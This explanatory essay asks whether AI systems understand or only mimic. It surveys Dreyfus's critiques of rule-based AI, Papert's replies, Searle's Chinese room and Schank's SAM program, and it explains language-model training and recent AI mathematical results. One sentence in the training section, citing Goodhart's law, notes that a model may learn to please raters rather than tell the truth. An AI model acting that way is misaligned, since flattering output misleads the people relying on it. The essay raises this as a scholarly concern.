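# Do AI systems understand, or only mimic? The Dreyfus and Searle critiques from 1965 to 2026

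## Symbols, statistics and understanding

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since about 1950 over whether a computer can understand anything or can only imitate someone who does. Two philosophers at Berkeley gave the sceptical side its best-known arguments. Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and in later books that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can never by itself produce understanding. His thought experiment, the Chinese room, describes a man who follows rules for answering in Chinese without knowing the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Dreyfus's work among the antecedents of Searle's. Both philosophers wrote about the hand-written programs of their day, though Searle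 meant his argument to hold for any digital computer. The dispute has since moved to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. These models now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

A mathematical result from May 2026 shows how opinion divides. OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had settled the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Mathematicians had long believed that, for large *n*, arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of *n*. Outside mathematicians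 checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. The announcement "shook the mathematical world", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

Some mathematicians saw this as thinking, or close to it. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who concluded that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI that I find exciting in itself". OpenAI collected and published these reactions. Critics of language models already had a description that would cover any such output. The linguist Emily Bender classifies the models as "synthetic media generating machines" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ethicist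 David Leslie wrote in 2023 that they "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". Keller and Eisenmann quote his remark in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) in order to dispute it. In the critics' view, even a new and correct answer is only a statistically likely string of words, and any intelligence in it belongs to the people who wrote the training text.

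### Four claims inside the charge

People who call a model's answers a statistical trick may mean any of four things, and they often mean several at once.

They may mean that the output is memorised, so the model is repeating, with small changes, an answer that somebody once wrote down. Researchers can test this claim about an answer's origin fairly directly by searching the training text for the answer, writing new questions after the training data closed, or altering the names and numbers in old ones. The unit distance result is strong evidence against memorisation in its own case, since there was no known counterexample to copy. OpenAI describes the proof as bringing ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. Those ideas were already in the literature, but their use on this question was new.

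A different complaint is that the model relies on shallow shortcuts. A program could solve a good share of school word problems by multiplying the two numbers whenever it finds the word "each". It would not be memorising, since it would get right answers to questions it had never met. But asked how many apples each of four children gets from a bag of twelve, it would answer forty-eight. To find shortcuts, researchers change a question so that the cue no longer leads to the right answer, or they examine the network's internal workings to see what it computes. Such failures are fairly common. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a review of what people mean by the term, note that top models overfit to popular benchmarks and perform poorly when the test data shift slightly. They add that a poor performance can also hide a competence that would appear under other conditions,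 so a single failure does not prove that the model lacks it.

Someone may accept that the model neither copies nor cheats and still hold that the words mean nothing to it. Searle held this view, and he assumed that his imaginary program answered every question correctly. Further test scores therefore have no bearing on the claim. The relevant considerations are arguments about where meaning comes from and facts about a system's grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol to the thing in the world it stands for.

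The final claim is that the system has no experience of understanding or of anything else. Behaviour is weak evidence here, because a network trained on human writing will produce sentences about feelings whether or not it has any. Chen and colleagues observe that there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it. In his later work Searle tied understanding closely to consciousness. Philosophers who reject that link can say, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language.

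### Terms from Turing, early AI and philosophy

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Most readers have taken Turing to mean that a machine which passes for a person is intelligent. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, instead reads Turing as replacing the question of what intelligence is with the question of whether we would take the machine to be intelligent. Turing also compared a version of his game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Seventy years later critics called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability.

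Rapaport considers "Have language models passed the Turing test?" an ill-formed question, because there are many Turing-like tests with different rules and judges. An ordinary user in a friendly chat may well take a model for an intelligent partner even if an expert who probes for weak points does not. Both tests measure what a machine can do in conversation, so a critic can accept the result and still deny that the words mean anything to the machine.

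The programs that Dreyfus and Searle criticised belonged to symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. A programmer writes down facts as explicit symbols, along with rules for deriving new symbols from old ones. The machine can then derive "Socrates is mortal" from "Socrates is a man" and "every man is mortal". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the approach, claimed in 1976 that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Neural networks, the other main tradition, store numbers instead of sentences and learn by adjusting them.

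A symbolic program's rules apply to symbols by their form. For example, one rule may let the machine write down P from any string of the form "P and Q", whatever P means. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Searle held that computers have only syntax.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite its resemblance to the everyday word "intention", it has no special connection to purposes. A wish for chocolate is about chocolate, and a thought about Harry Potter is about Harry Potter, even though he doesn't exist. Asking whether a model's words mean anything to the model is roughly the same as asking whether it has intentionality.

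Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Similarly, a brick or a wooden wedge can be a doorstop as long as it holds the door. If functionalists are right about minds, a computer made of silicon could understand if it had the right program. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer does understand and has other mental capacities. He did not object to what he called "weak AI", the use of computers to simulate mental abilities in order to study them.

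### How a language model learns to predict

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model's basic task is to give a probability to every token that might come next.

One can do a crude version of this by counting. Suppose the entire training text consists of two sentences, "the dog chased the cat" and "the dog saw the bird". The word "the" occurs four times, with these words after it:

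| Word after "the" | Count | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| cat | 1 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| bird | 1 | 0.25 | 2 bits |

The last column scores each prediction by its loss, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the table gave to the word that came next. The loss is 2 bits for a probability of 0.25, 1 bit for 0.5 and 0 bits for 1. In the sentence "the dog chased the cat", starting after the first word, the loss for "dog" is 1 bit. The loss for "chased" is also 1 bit, because "dog" is followed once by "chased" and once by "saw" in the text. The loss for the second "the" is 0 bits, because "chased" is always followed by "the", and the loss for "cat" is 2 bits. The total is 4 bits for four predictions, an average of 1 bit. A better predictor has a lower average loss on new text.

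Even this table does more than memorise. Drawing words from it in proportion to their probabilities can produce "the dog saw the cat", which appears nowhere in the training text. But the method is about as shallow as possible, because it uses only the previous word to predict the next, and it fails easily. The table gives "fish" zero probability after "the", so any sentence containing "the fish" has infinite loss, and it has no entry for what follows "bird".

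Engineers used to improve such tables by counting longer runs of words, known as n-grams, and by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive values. But the number of possible runs grows rapidly with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ runs of ten words. Nearly all of these never occur in any text, and a plain table of counts provides no information about a run it does not contain.

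A neural network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) rather than keeping a row for each run of words. It passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic, which produce a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The arithmetic depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, a step called attention lets the vectors of earlier tokens alter those of later ones. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. During training, the network predicts the next token of real text, the software computes the loss as in the table, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If the right word had a probability of 0.25, that probability rises slightly.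 The process repeats over an enormous amount of text.

The network uses the same parameters in every context, so what it learns from one sentence affects its predictions for others. If the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" lie close together, "chased" will get a fair probability after "puppy" even if that pair never occurred in the training text. This is the main difference between the network and a table of counts. It does not refute the memorisation claim, because a network with billions of parameters can also store passages word for word. Researchers have to find out case by case how much of its output comes from storage.

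A popular name for all this is "super-autocomplete", which Rapaport accepts as a first approximation. It is a fair description of the training task, but it is less clear whether it describes what happens inside the network. Keller and Eisenmann think it is a mistake to infer simple processing from a simple objective. They draw a comparison with evolution, whose primary objectives amount to staying alive and reproducing, yet which led to animals that protect territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery, but finding out whether this happened in a particular network requires looking inside it.

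Prediction is only the first stage of training. Engineers next train the model on examples of instructions and suitable replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Models for harder problems go through a further stage on tasks that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a test. The model writes a long run of tokens before its answer, and the program checks the answer. Training then makes runs that led to correct answers more likely, even if no person has written such a run before.

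After these stages, a model's probabilities lean towards what raters like and checkers accept, so it is out of date to say that current models just continue text as the internet would. The worry about shortcuts remains, and may get worse. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a model may learn what pleases raters instead of what is true. On the meaning claim, however, they point out that human feedback adds a causal path from the world, through the people who judge, to what the model writes. Whether such a path is enough for meaning is disputed, and it has no obvious bearing on experience.

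### What people mean by understanding

Much of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each time with a measured distance. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Which program understands falling objects better?

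If understanding is a reliable ability, LOOK-UP wins on that test. But most people who use the word this way also expect the ability to extend to new cases, which is why designers of AI tests put such effort into questions unlike the training data. Asked about a time that is not in the list, say 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives nothing. Ludwig Wittgenstein's view of language fits this sense of understanding, since he held that to understand the word "bottle" is to be able to use it appropriately in different contexts.

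Others mean that the system has a model of the subject, an internal pattern of activity that carries information about the subject and helps to produce the output. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only instances of it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that present networks often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, in part because what they learn is only weakly unifying. On this view, understanding lies in the internal model, and test scores are indirect evidence of it. A weakness of the view is that a system could contain a model without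 being able to apply it, and a person whose brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but who kept misapplying it would hardly count as understanding the law.

A third use of the word concerns reference. Suppose a system sorts some photographs into "class 949". Neither its accuracy nor the label reveals what the class represents. To find out, one has to consult the training pictures, which showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them. Those who stress reference hold that a system's words or categories are about strawberries only if their history connects them to strawberries in the right way. They disagree over whether reading what people wrote about strawberries is enough. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, a comment on expert interviews, Downes (2026) reports Bender's view that humans, unlike machines, attach meaning to words, and objects that nobody has explained how humans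 do it. The objection is reasonable, but this gap in knowledge is not evidence that machines also attach meaning to words.

Understanding can also mean grasping something consciously. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not had the experience, not that she cannot define the word. Some philosophers think that understanding another person's grief also depends on experience. The case for requiring conscious experience is weaker for subjects like gravity, and even in people the feeling of having understood is an unreliable guide to whether they have.

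Each of these uses also requires saying who or what is supposed to understand. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for neural networks, objected in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) to the idea that AI had done it alone, since Alpöge had guided the work over months. Chen and colleagues would ask separately whether Claude understands the proof and whether Alpöge and Claude understand it as a unit, and the answers could differ. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede,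 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, are concerned with human readers. They argue that a proof should be something that mathematicians can share and that gives them insight, so their complaint would stand even if Claude understood every line.

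## Dreyfus against rule-based AI, 1964 to 1979

Hubert Dreyfus took up AI in the early 1960s, when he was a junior philosophy instructor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some of his students also studied with Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory. According to Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I.* (1985), they told Dreyfus that the philosophy of mind he was teaching was out of date, because AI researchers were about to solve perception and understanding. Dreyfus thought this could not be true because, following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, he believed that people cope with the world through skills and shared practices that nobody could write down as rules. A program that coped with the world using only rules would have counted against Heidegger's whole school.

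Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Martin and Williams (2025) recount in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* that his job was to study the philosophical issues that "thinking machines" raise. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had done some of their early AI research at RAND with the programmer J. C. Shaw. Paul Armer, who hired Dreyfus, thought he was getting an impartial critic. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer delayed the resulting paper, then decided he shouldn't withhold it just because he disliked its conclusion.

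In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 1965, Dreyfus complained that philosophers were debating whether robots could think or fall in love without asking what computers could do. He asked, more modestly, how far anyone could program a digital computer to do simple things that children do, such as play games, solve easy problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. Because this was a question about performance, a working program could prove him wrong, which is not true of Searle's later argument.

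### Early success and stalled progress

Dreyfus measured the field against forecasts Simon made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In the years that followed, Dreyfus saw a recurring pattern in which an impressive early result was followed by a bold prediction and then by very little further progress.

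Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs did less well. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that could beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program in 1958, but a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in its last official game, in October 1960. Dreyfus remarked that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full-sized board.

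Work on problem solving had begun with the same three researchers' Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic of formal logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but can fail. Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), could work out how to get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without any missionary being eaten. By the end of 1962, Newell had conceded that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. Meanwhile, the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Dreyfus concluded that fast mechanical calculation had done better than the attempt to copy human thinking.

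Dreyfus's best evidence came from machine translation. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary that converted Russian into English piece by piece, and over the next decade five government agencies spent about $16 million on the field. But by 1963 Oettinger called the outlook for good automatic translation grim. Pattern recognition had no easy early success. Programs could read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters, but nearly all of them needed a programmer to choose the features the machine looked for.

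Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and added two later setbacks. In 1966 a government report found no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and in 1967 Newell and a colleague announced that they were ending work on GPS.

Researchers tended to count each result as a step towards human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that, by that standard, the first man to climb a tree made progress towards the moon. The comparison is fair only if reaching human intelligence requires a different kind of machine, and a decade of slow progress cannot show that it does. Dreyfus granted that only experiment could determine how far faster computers and cleverer programs would go. To argue that they had a limit, he needed to explain what people do that programs did not.

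### Three human abilities and four kinds of activity

Dreyfus took his account of "fringe consciousness" from a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, then worked through moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He thought that cues from all over the board had stayed at the edge of the player's awareness and made one area look promising. Similarly, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a façade because one is dimly aware of the rooms behind it. Dreyfus rejected the suggestion that the player had been counting out unconsciously, asking why he would switch to a slow conscious process if the unconscious one was fast and accurate.

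Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that chess programs already had a similar division of labour. One routine, the "plausible move generator", chose the moves worth examining, and a search then examined them. A machine could also check every piece on the board in turn, which Dreyfus had treated as hopeless. Programs of the time chose moves badly, but that is a difference of degree and does not establish that people have a kind of processing that no program could match.

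Dreyfus drew on work on GPS to describe the human ability to tell the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon had compared the program's steps with the remarks of a student solving the same logic problem. At one point the student saw that applying a certain rule would undo an earlier step, so he went back and corrected that step. GPS applied the rule again. A later planning program could ignore unimportant changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P", but Dreyfus noticed that its programmers had supplied the insight themselves by sorting the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before it ran. If they had left the sorting to another program, that program would have needed its own way of telling what was essential, and so on without end.

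Dreyfus was right that programmers did part of the thinking credited to their programs. His regress argument is less convincing as evidence of a limit on machines, because people would face the same regress if nothing stopped it. He thought people's needs stop it by giving them a vague sense that something is wrong, which guides their search before they can say what the problem is. He did not show that machines could not have something that plays the same role.

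To illustrate how people tolerate ambiguity, Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on translation. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know the pen is a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out. Dreyfus added that people also leave meanings vague when precision is unnecessary. "Stand near me" can mean one thing to a child in a crowd and "stay within a mile" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact distance. Today's language models routinely handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's, which disproves his claim about all programs, though he was right that a dictionary and a grammar would not be enough.

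Dreyfus thought that recognising complicated patterns called for all three abilities at once. Someone can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical one, without being able to list any feature that all Cézannes share. He then sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on these abilities:

| Area | Examples | How people learn it | Could a digital computer do it? |
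|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Repetition | Yes |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, everyday language, loosely defined problems | Examples | No |
| Simple formal: exact rules and manageable calculation | Tic-tac-toe, nim, checkers | Rules | Yes |
| Complex formal: exact rules but too many possibilities to go through | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Rules and practice | Only to a small extent |

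For everyday language and chess, Dreyfus recommended that people and computers work together. He argued that a chess player who picked out a promising area and let a machine work through the possible moves would be a formidable opponent. He wrote that significant progress by machines alone would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only known example.

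### What Dreyfus said about chess

Within a year the press had turned Dreyfus's remarks on chess into something close to a prediction. In June 1966 *The New Yorker* recalled Simon's forecast of a computer champion and reported Dreyfus's view that "computers can't, and won't". Martin and Williams point out that this could mean either that no computer would become champion within Simon's ten years or that none ever would.

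In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and MacHack won easily. A computing newsletter reprinted the game with only the comment "no chess program can play even amateur chess", a phrase from the 1965 paper. Dreyfus objected that he had been describing existing programs, not predicting what later ones could do. Martin and Williams found a 1997 *Newsweek* article that credited Dreyfus with the claim that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, although he had only reported that one child had beaten one program.

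Dreyfus was therefore right to complain of misquotation. He had even said that chess, as a finite game with exact rules, could in principle be calculated from start to finish. But he had also put chess among the "uncomputable games" and written that significant progress there needed a new kind of computer. In 1972 he added that MacHack seemed to have reached its limit, as one would expect from the limitations of digital computers. Both predictions failed. Simon's forecast also failed. When Dreyfus's book appeared, five years after Simon's deadline, the best chess program played at best like a weak amateur, and a computer did not beat the world champion until 1997.

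### Nim and the argument by elimination

Martin and Williams reconstruct the reasoning behind the word "uncomputable" as an argument by elimination. A program might play chess by tracing every possible line of play to the end, using a formula that makes search unnecessary, or using heuristics to search only promising lines. If none of these is feasible, chess is not computable in practice.

A computer cannot play chess by tracing every possible line of play to the end. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that chess has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that went through a million games a second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years to finish.

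The game of nim shows why this is not enough to settle the matter. Two players take turns removing matches from several rows. A player may take any number of matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows hold three, four and five matches, and write each number in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones:

| Matches in row | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
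| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Column total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The winning method is to leave every column total even. Here only the "twos" column is odd, so the player takes two matches from the row of three. That leaves rows of one, four and five, with column totals of 2, 0 and 2. The opponent has to change exactly one row, which makes at least one total odd, and the player can always make them all even again. When no matches remain, every total is zero, which is even, so the player who keeps to this method takes the last match. A computer called Nimrod played this way at the Festival of Britain in 1951, without looking ahead.

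Nobody knew of such a formula for chess in 1965, and nobody knows of one now. But as Martin and Williams observe, Dreyfus gave no general argument that one could not exist. Papert had made a similar complaint. He wrote that whether a short method exists for perfect chess is a hard mathematical question that general remarks about human psychology cannot answer.

Dreyfus put more effort into ruling out heuristics. A rule such as "do not give up a queen for a pawn" holds only when other things are equal, and a strong player knows when to break it. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could put this knowledge into further rules. He may have been right, but a program does not need all of a strong player's judgement if its rules are good enough for fast calculation to make up the difference. Samuel's checkers program had already shown that a machine can beat good players at a game it cannot calculate to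 the end. Dreyfus's argument by elimination also fails if it left out a possibility. Martin and Williams think it did, because IBM's Deep Blue, which won in 1997, also drew on a store of 700,000 grandmaster games.

### Papert's rebuttal

AI researchers took the RAND paper badly. According to Dreyfus, participants at a 1966 RAND meeting about it called it "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". When one participant defended the paper's proposal that people and computers should work together, Papert objected to giving Dreyfus credit for anything. Papert's written reply of January 1968 is just as hostile, but it contains detailed criticism, much of it sound.

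Some of Papert's criticism concerns arithmetic. Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs by saying that a machine could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. Papert took the average number of legal moves to be about seven in checkers and thirty in chess. Looking six moves ahead means examining 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. At twenty moves, even checkers requires about 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences, which would take about 2,500 years at a million a second. So checkers programs were not exploring every possibility that far ahead either. The two games differ in how fast the possibilities multiply, which Dreyfus had treated as a difference in kind.

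Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, a criticism that has held up especially well. He asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do, and whether a program played bad chess because it was a computer or because it lacked knowledge. He thought an intelligent system would have to be large because it would need a great deal of knowledge. On that view, the failure of small programs was to be expected.

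Papert also attacked Dreyfus's evidence for stagnation. Most of the programs in the 1965 paper came from an anthology of early work published in 1963, and a survey that stops at the early work will find little progress after it. Dreyfus had also stressed that MIT's robot arm needed minutes to pick up a block. The experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easy to reprogram, and they cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's comment was in press. Papert compared AI with aviation, where researchers had stopped building whole aeroplanes and turned to specialised problems. This argument is weaker, because researchers in a stalled field could make the same comparison. The end of GPS and the 1966 verdict on machine translation suggest that parts of AI had stalled.

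Papert showed that Dreyfus had quoted selectively. Dreyfus had ridiculed the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for his excitement over a computer proof of an elementary theorem, that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Ashby was praising the proof for its simplicity, but Dreyfus left out the sentence in which he said it could be written in about three lines. Dreyfus also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener on how well chess machines played, but omitted the next sentence, which said that they could go badly wrong. These omissions undermine the charge that researchers had misled the public, but they do not affect the list of failed forecasts.

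### The four assumptions of 1972

In his book, Dreyfus asked why researchers remained so confident after these setbacks. He answered that they took four assumptions for granted, when each was a hypothesis that needed evidence.

The biological assumption is that the brain works with the equivalent of on/off switches, and neurons do seem to either fire or not fire. Dreyfus replied that the information may lie in the rate of firing, which varies continuously. He could cite John von Neumann, a pioneer of the digital computer, who suspected in 1956 that the nervous system uses different principles from a digital machine. Dreyfus's reading of the neurophysiology of the time was reasonable, but it matters little for AI, since a machine doesn't need to work like a brain to do what a brain does. Dreyfus himself said that even a digital brain would not guarantee success for the kind of program that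 Simon and Minsky were writing.

The psychological assumption is that the mind operates on bits of information by following formal rules. Dreyfus thought this view confused the ordinary meaning of "information" with Shannon's, which concerns the choice between possible signals and not what they mean. He also argued that a process can fit a calculation without carrying it out. Planets, for example, do not solve differential equations to stay in their orbits. That point is correct, and it still applies whenever someone infers from a successful computer model that the brain runs the same program. Newell and Simon spoke of general laws even though their account of a single student solving logic problems left five exceptions. They claimed too much, but an incomplete theory is not necessarily false. Dreyfus's criticism also applies only to researchers who wanted to explain human thought. As Papert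 pointed out, someone who just wanted a machine that played chess could ignore it.

The epistemological assumption, that all knowledge can be expressed in formal rules, mattered to anyone writing programs by hand. Dreyfus traced it back to Plato's demand that real knowledge be stated in explicit definitions. His 1965 paper had considered an argument for the assumption, that because the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, a digital computer with enough time and memory could solve the equations that describe it. He accepted that this was possible in principle, though he thought it impossible in practice. But he said such a program would be handling facts about chemicals and would not contain the person's knowledge as rules.

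This concession weakened Dreyfus's conclusion. If a digital machine could in principle behave intelligently without anyone having written down what it knows, then his argument counts against hand-written rules, not digital computers. Papert made the same point with a thought experiment in which people watch a sealed computer sort cubes into two stacks. They could find approximate descriptions of how it chose, but might never find the exact criterion, and could end up declaring that no program could imitate a computer. Failing to find tidy rules for a skill therefore does not prove that a machine cannot have it. Neural networks, which learn without such rules, later provided real examples.

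The ontological assumption is that everything in the world relevant to intelligent behaviour can be broken down into separate facts that mean the same in every situation. Dreyfus held that people instead always find things already connected and meaningful, and only sometimes pick out separate facts. His example in 1965 was betting on a horse race. The horse's age, record and jockey are usually enough to go on, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

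Papert called this the "superhuman human fallacy", since people also overlook allergies and quarrels and lose their bets. He had an equally good reply to Dreyfus's related claim that a computer interpreting language would get stuck in a circle, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words. By the same reasoning, Papert said, nobody could solve the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99, since each unknown depends on the other, yet the solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 1. Dreyfus had concluded that no method existed because he could not imagine one.

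These replies refute the claim that the task is logically impossible, but they do not explain how to do it. The equations are easy because someone has already written down exactly how *x* and *y* depend on each other, and nobody had done that for the words of an ordinary conversation. People do not avoid the difficulty by being fallible, either. A bettor who hears about the quarrel usually sees at once that it matters, without first reviewing everything else he knows. The relevance problem is to explain how a person or a machine picks out what matters in this way. Papert agreed that ambiguity in speech, vision and text was a serious practical difficulty, but he denied that Dreyfus had done anything to clarify it.

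Research in the 1970s gave Dreyfus some support on this point. MIT researchers had built SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a small world of toy blocks, reason about it and learn the name of a new shape. They and others hoped to extend such "microworlds" step by step until they covered the real world. They failed, and Science 85 describes the failure as the probable turning point in how researchers saw the field's prospects. The ontological assumption fits a blocks world unusually well because the designer decides beforehand which few facts can matter.

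By the time Dreyfus published a revised edition of his book in 1979, many researchers had given up the idea that intelligent machines were close, but few accepted his reasons. Simon dismissed the arguments as "garbage", and Roger Schank of Yale, himself a critic of microworlds, called Dreyfus a mystic. Much of the field turned to writing down knowledge about the whole world in explicit form, which Dreyfus thought impossible. Robert Wilensky, who ran the AI laboratory at Berkeley, agreed that some things resist formal treatment more than others, but asked why anyone should say so early that the attempt would fail. Dreyfus did not think failure could be formally proved, so he could only point to the results so far.

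## Searle's Chinese room of 1980 and the replies to it

Roger Schank's group at Yale was among those who tried to give computers everyday knowledge in explicit form. In the mid-1970s the group built SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, a program that read short stories about events such as a restaurant meal and answered questions about them. Dreyfus had asked how far such programs could go. Searle supposed that one of them worked perfectly and asked whether it would then understand the stories.

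### What Schank's programs did

Stories leave out most of what happens. If a man orders lobster in a restaurant and later leaves a large tip, readers assume that he ate the lobster, although the story doesn't include this. Schank's group first tried to fill such gaps by having a program infer causes and effects one at a time. Schank explained in *Language and Memory* (1980) that this does not work for restaurants, because nobody can infer step by step from a man's walking in that he will order and pay. People know the connection from experience. The group therefore wrote scripts, which Schank described as prepackaged chains of cause and effect.

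The restaurant script listed the usual events in order, the roles of customer, waiter and cook, and default values for anything a story left out. It was about 64,000 characters long. SAM had only two other regular scripts, for riding a bus and taking the subway. The program turned each sentence of a story into a notation for events, matched it to an event in the script and filled in the events between. It could then use the completed chain to write a summary, a longer retelling or answers to questions. It retold one restaurant story in both English and Chinese.

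Lehnert, in *What Makes SAM Run?*, describes how the program answered questions that begin with "why". The script arranged the customer's goals on three levels:

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Main goal | Eating |
| Subgoals, in order | Going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying, leaving |
| Smaller acts | Going to a table, getting a menu, getting a check |

Asked why the hostess gave John a menu, SAM found "getting a menu", moved up to the subgoal it served, and answered that she did so that John could order. Asked why John went to the restaurant, it moved up to the main goal and answered that he went so that he could eat. Paying had no later goal above it, so SAM moved to the next subgoal and answered that John paid so that he could leave.

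Other answers look more perceptive. If the hostess had brought the menu and someone asked whether the waiter had, SAM answered that the hostess had, though a plain "no" would have been correct. In the script, getting a menu was fixed and the person who brings it was variable, so the program processed the question as one about who brought the menu.

Lehnert was frank about SAM's limits. If a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor on his way from the kitchen and John eats it anyway, a person would guess that John had not seen it fall. SAM could not infer this because the script did not cover it. Lehnert also did not know how a program could tell that smoke from a wall is strange while smoke from a barbecue pit in a steak house is not. Both are examples of the relevance problem that Dreyfus had raised.

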